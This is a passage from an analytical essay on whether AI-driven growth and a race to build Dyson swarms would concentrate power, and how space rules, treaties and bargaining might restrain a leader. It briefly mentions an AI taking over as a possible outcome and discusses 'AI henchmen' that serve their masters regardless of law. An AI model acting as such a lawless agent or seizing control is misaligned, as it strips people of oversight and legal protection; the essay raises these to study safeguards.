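Even when every division is proportional to economic strength, the follower's share depends on when the division happens. The follower would get 40% at the start, 31% at year ten and 14% at year 15. If growth stopped at the limit of 500, it would get half from year 23 onwards. Rules about when anyone may start claiming space resources could therefore affect the outcome. A moratorium from year ten to year 15 would cut the follower's share by more than half, while one from year ten to year 23 would raise it by more than half. A country that expects to fall behind should want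 a division either very soon or very late.

### Whether such growth is likely

All of this assumes an acceleration in growth that most economists don't forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute and coauthors, surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts on AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to be growing at 2.5% a year by 2030, slightly above official forecasts. Asked to suppose rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many tasks, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and the median AI expert 5.3%, Morningstar reports. Even at 5.3%, output would take more than 13 years to double, while Davidson's argument requires it to double about every two years.

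Economists mostly expect slow growth because of bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call them weak links. In their model, production consists of many tasks, all of them essential, and a great deal of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A simple case has two tasks, with total output Y given by

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts done of each task. If both are 2, total output is 1. If machines make Y₁ infinite while people still do the other task at the old rate, total output rises only to 2.

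Jones and Tonetti fitted their full model to American data since 1950 and simulated the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. Both results are preliminary. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

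Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a much earlier date. In their model, research in one industry raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedbacks outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of work elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

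The condition for an explosion is easiest to see for AI software alone. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a standard model of research and lets AI do the researching:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

A is the efficiency of the AI, C is the computing power it runs on, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With C fixed, A grows to infinity in a finite time if λ is greater than β. Davidson's formula for output has the same form with an exponent of 2. If the exponent is exactly 1, a leader and a follower keep their relative positions, and if it is below 1, the follower gains. Whether a lead widens therefore depends on the relative sizes of λ and β, which economists have to estimate and which may differ between software and steel.

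There is some evidence that the software loop has begun. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them and are on track to do most AI research and development within a few years. It lists the erosion of checks on power between states as one of the main risks. But outgrowing the rest of the world requires faster mining and construction, which isn't the same as faster AI research.

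Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast physical production could grow if machines did all the work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) uses the American government's tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate how quickly factories, machines and robots could reproduce themselves. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output could double about once a year. A more technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, allows for construction delays, costlier mining and an end to cheap fossil fuels, and estimates a doubling time of 1.2 years with factories running around the clock. The doubling time rises to about 2.2 years if people also consume a good part of what the economy makes. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023), a review of the theory, also found that full automation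 of production would dramatically raise growth.

The two sides disagree less than their forecasts suggest. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once the last weak links are gone, and Binder grants that slow growth is the right forecast if full automation never happens. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The open question is when machines will be able to do nearly everything. That depends on technology and can't be inferred from past growth rates. The survey and the historical calibration are good evidence about partial automation but weak evidence about a world without human labour.

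The growth Binder expects is fast but steady, so large economies don't grow faster than small ones. A country can still get ahead by starting first. If the country with an output of 60 begins doubling every year two years before the country with 40, it reaches 240, or 86% of the total, and keeps that share once the other starts growing at the same rate. With a doubling time of 2.2 years, the same head start gives it 74%. The real figures would be lower at first, since Binder expects the early build-out to take several years to double overall production. A country can also get ahead by saving more. If two economies start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years.

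Bottlenecks may not protect a late starter either. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Even this limited growth would take the leader in the example from 60 to 1,200, which is 97% of world output if a follower that hadn't started remained at 40. So the length of the head start may matter more than whether growth is superexponential, and a follower's best protection is to automate soon after the leader does.

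### What the models leave out

Davidson sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop one of them from pulling ahead. This omission matters because a larger economy doesn't guarantee control. The American economy is many times larger than Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to a country that could destroy its cities. In an interview with Rodriguez, the security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that even an AI-assisted first strike that was 95% effective would leave this danger in place, and that nobody could test such a strike in advance. Winter-Levy put the objection to Davidson, who agreed that the piece had overlooked it but replied that a large enough economic lead would probably bring the technology to disarm a nuclear rival. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from January 2026, Davidson and William MacAskill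 discuss why producing twice as much as a rival could bring a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. A growth model cannot represent the possibility that a rival expecting to be disarmed might act before then.

The models have no explicit variable for law, but their assumptions depend on it. The leader stays ahead by banning exports, the alliance by agreeing whom to exclude, and the company by winning its antitrust cases. In each case governments help decide who ends up with AI power, so a lead in AI doesn't depend on technology alone. These rules apply on Earth, however, and affect space indirectly, by changing who has power.

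Davidson's model contains no space rules, so it can't test the strong form of the downstream claim. In the model, a country with more than half of world output could, under certain conditions, come to produce nearly all of it. That supports the conditional form, which requires power to end up in one place. But Davidson is unsure whether the spread of technology would keep every country or alliance below 90% of world output, and gives no probability.

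## Engineering estimates of whether space starts a second contest

If AI leaves power on Earth divided, the competition could start again in space, where a small head start might grow into control of the Sun's output. Jordan Stone describes three contests. An actor could win the first, for Earth, by controlling the most powerful superintelligence or by mastering self-replicating machines. If nobody wins it, rivals compete for the Solar System, which an actor could dominate with a Dyson swarm. If nobody wins that either, they compete to reach the galaxy's other stars. Stone guesses that the contest for Earth settles about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the Solar System nearly all the rest.

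Stone names some outcomes of the contest for Earth in which rules for space would matter little: everyone dies, an AI takes over, everyone follows the advice of an aligned and benevolent superintelligence, or a person or small group takes over and does not care what anyone else thinks. This view is close to the conditional form of the downstream claim, but Stone makes an exception for a ruler who is open to advice, because a plan for space that was ready in time might then have great influence.

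Otherwise the question is how much a head start in space is worth, which depends mostly on how fast a Dyson swarm can grow.

### How fast a Dyson swarm could grow

Stone's estimates build on a calculation by Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, of how long it would take to turn the planet Mercury into solar collectors. Their subject was the absence of visible aliens, which is more puzzling if spreading through the universe is easy. They considered technologies that known physics allows but nobody can yet build, and supposed that self-replicating machines and AI would plausibly be available within the next few millennia. The result is therefore a construction time, with no forecast of when construction might begin. It rests on these assumptions:

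- The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- Collectors turn a third of the sunlight that hits them into usable energy.
- A tenth of that energy throws material off the planet, and the rest goes into reprocessing it or is lost.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning a load of material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.

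Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to 3.9 kg per square metre, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

Solar collectors made from Mercury's material power the lifting of more material, which becomes more collectors. Sunlight at Mercury's average distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of panels yields 3 gigawatts, of which 300 megawatts are used to lift material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the panels can lift 33 kg a second, or roughly a million tonnes a year. The usable half makes about 135 square kilometres of new collectors. These start work five years later, and each square kilometre of them adds another 135 a year. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material leaving in the last four years. The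 last collectors reach their orbits five years later, about 36 years after the start.

Stone treats the five-year delay as essentially the time the swarm takes to double, but the two are very different. Growing from one square kilometre to the 4.2 × 10¹⁶ needed to surround the Sun takes about 55 doublings. At five years each, they would take 276 years. To fit into 36 years, they must average about eight months each. The same figure follows from the loop itself. If each square kilometre produces 135 more per year after a delay of τ years, the swarm settles into steady growth at a rate r that satisfies

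r = 135 × e^(−rτ)

With τ at five years, r is 0.98 per year, which means a doubling every 8.4 months.

Stone thinks a five-year delay is far too long for robots built after AGI, which might turn asteroid material into collectors in days or weeks. With a one-year delay, the swarm would double every 2.3 months. With a one-month delay, it would double every 12 days and surround the Sun in less than two years. At that speed, something other than the delay would presumably limit growth. Stone objects that the calculation ignores both refining and infrastructure. It does set aside nine-tenths of the energy for reprocessing and losses, but it lets the swarm expand whenever there is energy for it, without accounting for the building of mines, factories and launchers. Stone also suspects that a scarce ingredient might limit growth, such as a rare material for onboard computers or the argon that some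 thrusters use.

Heat is another limit, and the blogger thequantummilkman criticises the Mercury plan over it in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. A rough calculation suggests the problem is serious. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and about half of that work would fall in the final year. If waste heat equal to a tenth of the work stayed in the ground, the surface would have to reach about 5,000 kelvin to radiate it away, well above iron's boiling point of about 3,100 kelvin. Keeping the surface at 1,000 kelvin would stretch the job to more than a thousand years.

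But heat would hardly affect the early stages. On the same assumptions, it would not slow the mining until the swarm caught about three millionths of the Sun's output, which is some 7,000 times the sunlight that falls on Earth. A leader could be far ahead by then. Small bodies also shed heat much more easily than a planet. Stone expects builders to use asteroids and says these contain more than enough material. That is true only if the collectors are much thinner than Armstrong and Sandberg's average, because the whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

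Stone expects construction to start between 2035 and 2060, and a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years. The construction time comes mostly from an unpublished version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, reworked to include asteroids, refining costs and closer orbits. When a reader asked for the reasoning, Stone agreed that the range was poorly justified and amounted to a subjective opinion.

### What a head start is worth

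Stone warns that even 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 22 billion times what humanity now produces, or about 7 billion times if the collectors are one-third efficient, so Stone seems to have understated the multiple by a factor of ten. The same thousandth is 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Stone also claims that a builder with 0.1% of a swarm is at least 80% of the way to a whole one. This is correct, because the last thousandfold increase takes only ten of the 55 doublings needed.

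Stone estimates that the leader's collector area would be about 80 times its original size after four years and 150 times after five. If the leader began by spending $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. Both multiples imply a doubling time of about eight months, in line with Armstrong and Sandberg's model. If the swarm really doubled every five years, the area would be only 1.7 times its original size after four years.

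A cost of $40 billion wouldn't stop a great power, since NASA spends more than half of that every year. Stone argues more convincingly that the rival would need time to build and launch so much hardware, and the leader would keep growing meanwhile. The cost doubles with every eight months of delay. After eight years it would be about $2 trillion, if hardware prices stayed the same.

However, the rival may not need to catch up to get a share of space. If it starts small and grows at the same rate as the leader, the leader stays larger by the same factor, and the two divide the available space in that proportion. The table gives the leader's share, assuming that both start with arrays of equal size and neither interferes with the other.

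| Doubling time | One month's head start | One year's head start | Four years' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 50% | 53% | 64% |
| Eight months | 52% | 74% | 98% |
| One month | 67% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A year's head start therefore matters little if the swarm doubles every five years but is overwhelming if it doubles every month. The shares also depend on growth staying exponential until the room runs out. If heat or a scarce material slowed the leader first, the follower would narrow the gap, unless the leader had already claimed or guarded what was left.

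The position of a swarm of collectors matters as well as its size. Collectors closer to the Sun shade the ones behind them, so Stone expects builders to compete for ever closer orbits until their collectors overheat or melt. Stone sees this as a reason to doubt that several owners could share the Sun stably. But shading also weakens the first mover's advantage. Surrounding the Sun at half the distance takes only a quarter of the area, so a latecomer whose collectors tolerated more heat could take the light from a much larger swarm. Stone concludes that the best design might win. The best AI would probably produce the best design, so a contest decided by design supports the downstream claim more than one decided by starting early.

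### Whether rivals would leave a gap

One commenter on Stone's model agreed that a year's head start would be decisive, and argued that this is why nobody would get one. The commenter reasoned that anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth. Every faction with that technology would be expanding as fast as it could, and waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow for a century.

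The same commenter thought growth could be much faster than in Armstrong and Sandberg's model. Mercury's mass is roughly 10²³ kg, so a colony that began at 10⁹ kg would have to grow by 14 orders of magnitude, or about 47 doublings, to consume it. At one doubling a month, this would take about four years if heat could be ignored.

These two arguments point in opposite directions. Faster growth gives rivals a stronger reason to start at once, but they will still start at slightly different times, and faster growth also increases how much a rival loses by starting late. If industry doubles every month, a rival whose rocket launches a month late ends up with a third of the Sun instead of half.

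Stone replied that the gap might come from different strategies. A country that had fallen behind on Earth could put far more into space than its rivals thought sensible, even if this weakened its own economy and security. It might already have mines and factories in space, or its rivals might be too busy fighting for survival to respond. The reward would be large because space offers far more energy than Earth. Humanity could double its energy use only 13 times before matching the sunlight that reaches Earth, but 44 times before matching the Sun's whole output.

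Davidson doubted that the contest for the Solar System adds much, guessing that faster-than-exponential growth could continue on Earth long enough to give one actor a decisive strategic advantage. Thirteen doublings of energy use may well be enough for that, especially as output per unit of energy can rise too. Stone was open to the possibility that space matters little, and conceded that a large enough advantage in intelligence on Earth could defeat a Dyson swarm. Stone would be afraid to face a superintelligence even while controlling a swarm with a lesser AI. If Stone is right, the contest for the Solar System decides the outcome only among rivals whose AI is roughly equal.

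Stone also considered whether a leader could start in secret, perhaps by passing off the work as ordinary asteroid mining, but put the chance at only about 20% and did not expect the secret to last. Another commenter found the idea implausible because most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and the people working on its parts are scattered and short of money. The commenter said today's research is as far from a self-replicating factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery plant, and that closing the gap quickly would take a joint programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could run discreetly. This objection is convincing for the next few years, but it is weaker if AI can do most of the research, because a programme that needs few people is easier to hide. Even then, telescopes could detect the heat from a large swarm.

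An open head start seems more likely than a secret one, and Stone describes how one could happen. Transformative AI arrives in 2030. The American view that companies may own what they mine prevails, and one or two companies dominate asteroid mining. They hold legal or physical claims to many asteroids, and their machines are already in place. When one of them starts turning asteroids into solar panels to power more mining, it is about five years ahead of everyone else. With a doubling time of eight months, its operation would grow by a factor of 180 in those five years.

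The head start in this story comes partly from space law. Stone says that building a swarm to seize power is completely legal today and that each step has a precedent. NASA's Parker Solar Probe gathers solar energy in orbit around the Sun, and the agencies behind the Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx missions kept the asteroid material they brought home. Stone overstates how settled the law is, since states still disagree about whether a miner may own the ore. The two asteroid missions together returned about 130 grams, for science, which is a weak precedent for consuming whole asteroids.

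### Whether a leader could keep its rivals on Earth

A head start would be worth much more if the leader could stop anyone from following. *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025), by Fin Moorhouse, examines whether orbiting debris could do this, either accidentally or deliberately. Moorhouse describes it as a rough research note and is considerably uncertain about its numbers.

The collision model treats low Earth orbit as a shell evenly filled with fragments. The expected number of fatal collisions for a rocket passing through it is

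E = n × σ × v × T

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, v is their speed relative to the rocket, and T is the time it spends in the shell. The chance of getting through is e^(−E). Moorhouse estimates n × v from how often debris disables satellites, at about 10⁻¹¹ fatal hits per square metre per second. A rocket that presents 100 square metres for 500 seconds then has an expected 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions, or about one in 2 million launches. The risk is so low because a rocket crosses the shell in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays there for years.

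Debris could become much denser without anyone intending it. In Kessler syndrome, collisions produce fragments that cause further collisions, until the process runs away. Moorhouse's simplest model of it is

dN/dt = L − λN + βN²

Here N is the number of objects in orbit, L is the number launched each year, λ is the fraction removed each year, and β measures how often objects collide and break up. N can stabilize only if L is no more than λ²/(4β). With β at one in a million and λ at 5%, that limit is 625 objects a year, and the world launched about 3,000 in 2024. If λ were 12%, the limit would be 3,600, so in this crude model a moderate improvement in clearing away dead satellites would be enough to prevent runaway debris. Moorhouse puts the chance of runaway debris by the end of the century at 25%, but calls this a wild guess.

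Even a cascade of collisions in orbit would probably not trap anyone on Earth. On pessimistic assumptions, a rocket crossing the debris would have 0.005 expected collisions. With 50 times as much mass in orbit, the figure would be 0.25, and 78% of launches would still get through. This would raise the cost of each successful launch by about 28%. Satellites, including those that governments use to check arms control agreements, would be in far more danger.

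Debris released deliberately could be worse, and in Moorhouse's most pessimistic cases it would stop unprotected rockets. But protection improves a rocket's odds faster than extra launches do. If each rocket faced an average of ten collisions, a country would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance that at least one survived. Shielding that stopped nine hits in ten would cut the average to one, and more than a third of rockets would get through. Moorhouse thinks it more likely than not that rockets would ultimately get past the debris. Blocking launches this way would also be hard to do quickly or in secret, and other countries would have strong reasons to stop it.

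Moorhouse notes that an actor strong enough to withstand the rest of the world's response might as well take over Earth directly. Launch denial would then result from winning the contest for Earth rather than start a second one. However, the study covers only debris. It leaves out attacks on launch sites and on rockets in flight, which Moorhouse warns could be far more effective. There is therefore good evidence that rivals could still follow a leader into space if the leader used debris to stop them, but almost none that they could if it used other methods.

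### The stars, and whether a first division would last

Stone thinks a builder that dominates the Solar System could also decide who reaches the stars, since even a primitive swarm could power lasers to launch its own probes and interfere with other people's. The builder would have to prevent rival launches, because its larger supply of energy would gain it only a few weeks. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that sending probes to every galaxy within reach would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output, so a rival with only 1% of the swarm could launch the same fleet in 25 days. These figures assume that each probe delivers a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams. With a 500-tonne machine, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as a reasonable upper limit, the slowest version takes 11,400 years of the whole Sun's output, so the builder's share of the swarm would matter a great deal.

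The value of arriving early depends on whether settlers can hold a star system. Stone thinks defenders would have the advantage, needing perhaps a fifth or even a twentieth as much energy as an attacker of equal size. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and must wait another century after a strike lands to learn whether it worked. Meanwhile, the defender can repair damage with materials close at hand. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion about whole galaxies, drawing on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Lasers can't follow a target that moves after they fire, missiles that can steer are easy to push off course, and invading ships reveal themselves when they slow down. If so, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and the first division of space will last because nobody gains by fighting over it again. But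 Wiblin's conclusion applies to civilisations that have prepared and spread out, while one clustered around a few predictable objects remains very vulnerable. Stone likewise expects a newly arrived probe to be easy to attack until it has built its own swarm, which might take 20 years. A leader that arrives only weeks ahead of its rivals might therefore have to fight for each star.

The same reasoning implies that targets inside the Solar System have much less protection. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach Earth, so an attacker has nearly current information about its target, and collectors follow predictable orbits. Project Dyson (2026), which is drawing up plans for a swarm, reports the astronomer Brian Lacki's conclusion that most very large swarms would break up within a few million years without maintenance. That is far too slow to influence a race lasting decades.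 But owners who wanted their division of the Sun's energy to last would have to coordinate their collectors' orbits, so even an owner with a large lead would benefit somewhat from shared rules about orbits.

### What a rule could change

If one actor controls Earth, the contest for the Solar System never takes place, and these estimates give no reason to think that a space rule would restrain that actor. They matter mainly if power is divided, in which case they make the downstream claim harder to defend. Two rivals with equally good AI could still end up with very different shares because one started earlier. With the same distribution of AI power and a doubling time of eight months, the leader gets 98% of the Sun's output if it starts four years early, but 52% if a rule cuts its head start to a month. The difference is about a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If rivals obeyed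 such a rule, the strong form of the downstream claim would be false.

A common starting date is one way to narrow the gap. Another is to limit how many asteroids one company may claim, which would remove part of the head start in Stone's story. Inspections that revealed a project early would let rivals respond while they could still afford to match it. None of these measures requires negotiators to foresee what a mature swarm would look like, so they are less exposed to washout than a detailed plan for dividing the stars.

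A rule about starting dates would have to be enforced quickly. At roughly the pace of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the collectors would take about a decade to produce as much power as humanity does now. Until then, other governments would probably still have the means to stop a project that broke the rules. If the collectors doubled every month, those governments would have about a year. Faster growth makes the rule more valuable but leaves less time to enforce it, so inspectors and penalties would have to be in place before anyone began to build.

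## Bargaining theory on how a rule can restrain a stronger party

A limit on starting dates or asteroid claims needs somebody to enforce it, and the Outer Space Treaty provides no court or police force. People who hold the independent-lever view must therefore explain why a leader with the best AI would obey a rule it could break. Bargaining theory offers four possible reasons: other governments might intervene together, a promise of shares might make winning the AI race less valuable, the leader might lose the support of people it needs if it broke the rule, and existing rights might affect where negotiations start.

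### A line that tells others when to act

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think governments would be more likely to stop an exclusive grab if it clearly broke the law. An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a leader gets 0.6 of the Sun's output if it keeps to an agreement. It could try to grab more, which would give it 0.95 if it succeeded but only 0.1 if other governments intervened effectively. These numbers are illustrative and are not MacAskill and Moorhouse's. If q is the chance of effective intervention, the leader's expected share from a grab is

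0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.95 − 0.85q

This is more than 0.6 only if q is below about 0.41. The limit is lower if extra resources matter less to a leader that already has a lot. If the value of a share rises with its square root, for example, a grab pays only if q is below

(√0.95 − √0.6) / (√0.95 − √0.1) ≈ 0.30

A rule that raises q from 0.2 to 0.5 changes the leader's choice in both cases, because the expected share from a grab falls from 0.78 to 0.525, which is less than the agreement offers. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.2 doesn't change the choice, because the leader still grabs, and neither does raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, because the leader would have complied anyway. If the leader can defeat any intervention, the rule has no effect, because q stays near zero regardless of the law.

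A treaty could raise q this much without transforming any one government's behaviour. Suppose that stopping the leader takes three governments out of five, and that each decides independently. If each has a one-in-three chance of acting, the chance that at least three will act is 21%. If a clear rule raises each government's chance to one in two, that figure rises to 50%. Real governments also watch one another. A minister who would act only with two partners has to guess what those partners will treat as a breach, and a publicly stated rule makes this easier to guess.

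*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a standard work on why states fight by the political scientist James Fearon, gives reasons to doubt that a written rule would do so much. Fearon considers states that would each act only if the others did, and thinks it farfetched that a small number of them would fail to coordinate if that were their only difficulty. Five governments that all wanted to stop a grab could talk to one another. Agreeing on a rule in advance would still save time, which matters if collectors double every few months, but it wouldn't remove each government's temptation to leave enforcement to the other four.

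Fearon also models a grab directly. One state takes a larger share of whatever is in dispute, and the other has to accept this or fight. If both know everything relevant, the first state takes exactly as much as the second will tolerate:

x = p + c

Here x is the first state's share, p is its chance of winning a war, and c is the harm a war would do to the second state, as a fraction of the stakes. If the leader has a 60% chance of winning and a war would do its rivals harm equal to a tenth of the stakes, the leader takes 70%. If a rule brings in enough allies to cut the leader's chance to 40%, the leader takes 50%. In practice the leader doesn't know how much harm its rivals would accept to stop it, so it may take too much and start a war that nobody wanted.

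Rivals could try to prevent this by announcing that they would fight. But if they have nothing to lose by saying so, even a rival that intended to give way would say it, and the leader learns nothing. Fearon lists signals that a leader might believe because a rival that intended to give way would be less willing to send them, such as building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and staking one's reputation with voters. By this reasoning, the non-binding principles that the UN working group is drafting would do little to raise q. A treaty might do much more if it obliged its members to cut off trade with a violator and political leaders had publicly promised to uphold it.

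### A share for the loser

An agreement on space could also restrain competitors earlier, during the AI race. They have a strong reason to hurry if the winner will take everything beyond Earth, and guaranteeing the loser a share would weaken it.

David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works this out for two competitors who can each deploy AGI first. The AGI is worth V if it works safely, which it does with probability π, and deploying it costs I. If it fails, both competitors suffer a loss of D. The loser receives a fraction S of the value. The expected payoffs are

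First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Being first is better whenever V is greater than I / (π(1 − 2S)). The size of the catastrophe, D, does not affect this threshold because both competitors suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it. In this model, a worse catastrophe therefore does not slow the race. A larger share for the loser does slow it, and an equal split leaves neither side any reason to be first.

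Tan also calculates the share at which competitors would wait as long as a planner who cared about them both:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In an illustrative case with a deployment cost of 1, a catastrophe cost of 10 and an 80% chance of safety, the loser needs a 40% share of the prize. Giving the loser that share raises the prize value at which the competitors start to race from 1.25 to 6.25.

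But an agreement about space covers only part of that prize. If competitors value space at a tenth of the prize, promising the loser half of space gives it 5% of the whole and raises the prize value at which they start racing by only 11%. If they value space at nine-tenths of the prize, the same promise raises that value tenfold. Nearly all of the prize, measured in energy, is in space. But a company thinking about next year's revenue, or a general thinking about the next war, may give space almost no weight.

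In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much a smaller prize could slow AI companies down. In an illustrative scenario, three labs race through the last stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If arriving early were half as decisive for winning the prize, they would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. By Gan's formula, a binding promise to split half of the prize equally, whoever wins, would have the same effect. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, not on measurements of real companies.

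Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Gan expects the same weakness in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits, but each lab still gains as much from moving faster. Unlike such pledges, a promise of shares reduces that gain.

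If the promise only calms the race, it affects space by changing who gains AI power or how safely they gain it. It has an independent effect only if the winner hands over the shares.

### The people and machines a leader relies on

A leader that no foreign government can stop may still need its own people's cooperation. *Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes AI systems that refuse to breach chosen treaties, explains why human officials make breaches harder. Some object to what they are asked to do, and some may tell the press. Others fear foreign sanctions, prosecution or the end of their careers if a rival party comes to power. Allies and voters can also withdraw their support.

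A clear rule matters here because it lets all these people recognize when an order is a breach. Suppose that a grab succeeds only if ten officials all cooperate. If the law is vague and each has a 1% chance of refusing, the grab succeeds 90% of the time. If a clear law raises that chance to 10%, the grab succeeds only 35% of the time. This assumes that the officials decide independently and that the leader can't replace them, but AI could make it possible to replace them.

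O'Keefe calls AI systems that serve their masters without regard for the law "AI henchmen". In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that a government staffed by them would be more prone to tyranny. They propose that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design the agents to obey it. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it serves, but only within the law. Developers wouldn't have to translate statutes into code, because current AI systems can read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical assessment, traces the proposal to the law of agency, which has long assumed that people who act for others must still obey the law themselves. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a government should verify that AI agents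 will obey the law, even when told not to, before it gives them any of its power.

If the leader's miners, launch planners and soldiers were AI systems of this kind, a space treaty could restrain the leader even when q was zero. Its wording would then matter a great deal. Article II doesn't settle whether a miner may own the ore, and American law allows it, so a law-following AI in the United States might not refuse to consume an asteroid. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns more generally that laws written for people can fail to cover actions that are harmless until AI systems perform them at superhuman speed or scale. Asteroid mining may be an example, since bringing home a few grams is harmless but dismantling the whole belt may not be.

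A state could also leave the treaty by giving the one year's notice that Article XVI requires. After that, its AI systems would no longer have a treaty obligation to follow, unless their designers had told them to keep following the old text. The notice would at least warn everyone else, and a small project that doubled every eight months would grow less than threefold during that year.

### Where negotiations start

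Existing rights can restrain a stronger party because fighting to change them would destroy part of what is at stake. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) models two states that already share a territory. Let p be the stronger state's chance of winning a war and d the fraction of the territory's value that the war would destroy. The stronger state prefers the current division to war if its share is at least p(1 − d), and the weaker state does if the stronger state's share is at most p(1 − d) + d. Any existing division within this range, which has width d, can therefore last.

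With p at 80% and d at 30%, a division can last if it gives the leader between 56% and 86% of the resources. A rule that gave the leader 60% would survive, and so would one that gave it 85%. The difference is a quarter of the resources, which for the Sun's output is about 550 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If a rule gave the leader only 40%, the leader would demand more, and its rival would do better to concede 56% than to fight. A rule can make little difference when the leader is almost sure to win and fighting would destroy little. With p at 99% and d at 2%, only divisions that give the leader between 97% and 99% can last.

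Existing rights have less influence in Fearon's model of a grab, where the leader moves first and takes p + c, even if it started with much less. Rights held before the grab make no difference unless violating them makes other states more willing or able to fight. Space looks more like this case, because machines may be at work on an asteroid before anyone objects. Existing rights would count for more in arrangements that need everyone's continuing cooperation, such as dividing up crowded orbits around the Sun.

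Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that public discussion could set defaults before countries and companies begin serious negotiations. It recommends adding clauses to new space laws that would make claims beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement, and expects little resistance to them. There may be little resistance because nobody yet knows who would lose. But by Fearon's reasoning, if parties give up nothing by accepting a clause, their acceptance is weak evidence of who would fight for it. The clause might set the starting point for negotiations, but the parties would have to show in some other way that they meant to defend it.

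### Why a promise to share may not be believed

Bargaining becomes harder when power is shifting quickly. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if both sides know each other's strength and intentions perfectly. Fearon points out that the declining state may fight because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In July 1914, for example, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nothing would have held it to that promise once it was stronger.

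Powell shows that the same condition explains several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is greater than the surplus that the parties save by not fighting. In the simplest case, with states that care almost as much about the future as the present, the declining state attacks if

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the coming rise in its rival's chance of winning. If a war would destroy 10% of what is at stake, a rise of more than 11 percentage points is enough to cause one. If it would destroy 30%, the rise has to be more than 43 points. A period is the time from one bargain to the next, so slow diplomacy makes the problem worse. If the leader's chance of winning rises by two points a month, it has risen by only two points when negotiators meet monthly, but by 48 when a new agreement takes two years.

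Suppose that the leader in the earlier example promises its rivals 40% of the Sun's output, starting in ten years. When it makes the promise, q is 0.5, so a grab wouldn't be worthwhile. By the time the share is due, AI has made the leader so strong that q is close to zero. It can keep 0.6 by honouring the promise or take 0.95 by breaking it. Its rivals can foresee this, so the promise does nothing to calm the race. They may even attack its data centres or launch sites while they still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the years before superintelligence and concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant.

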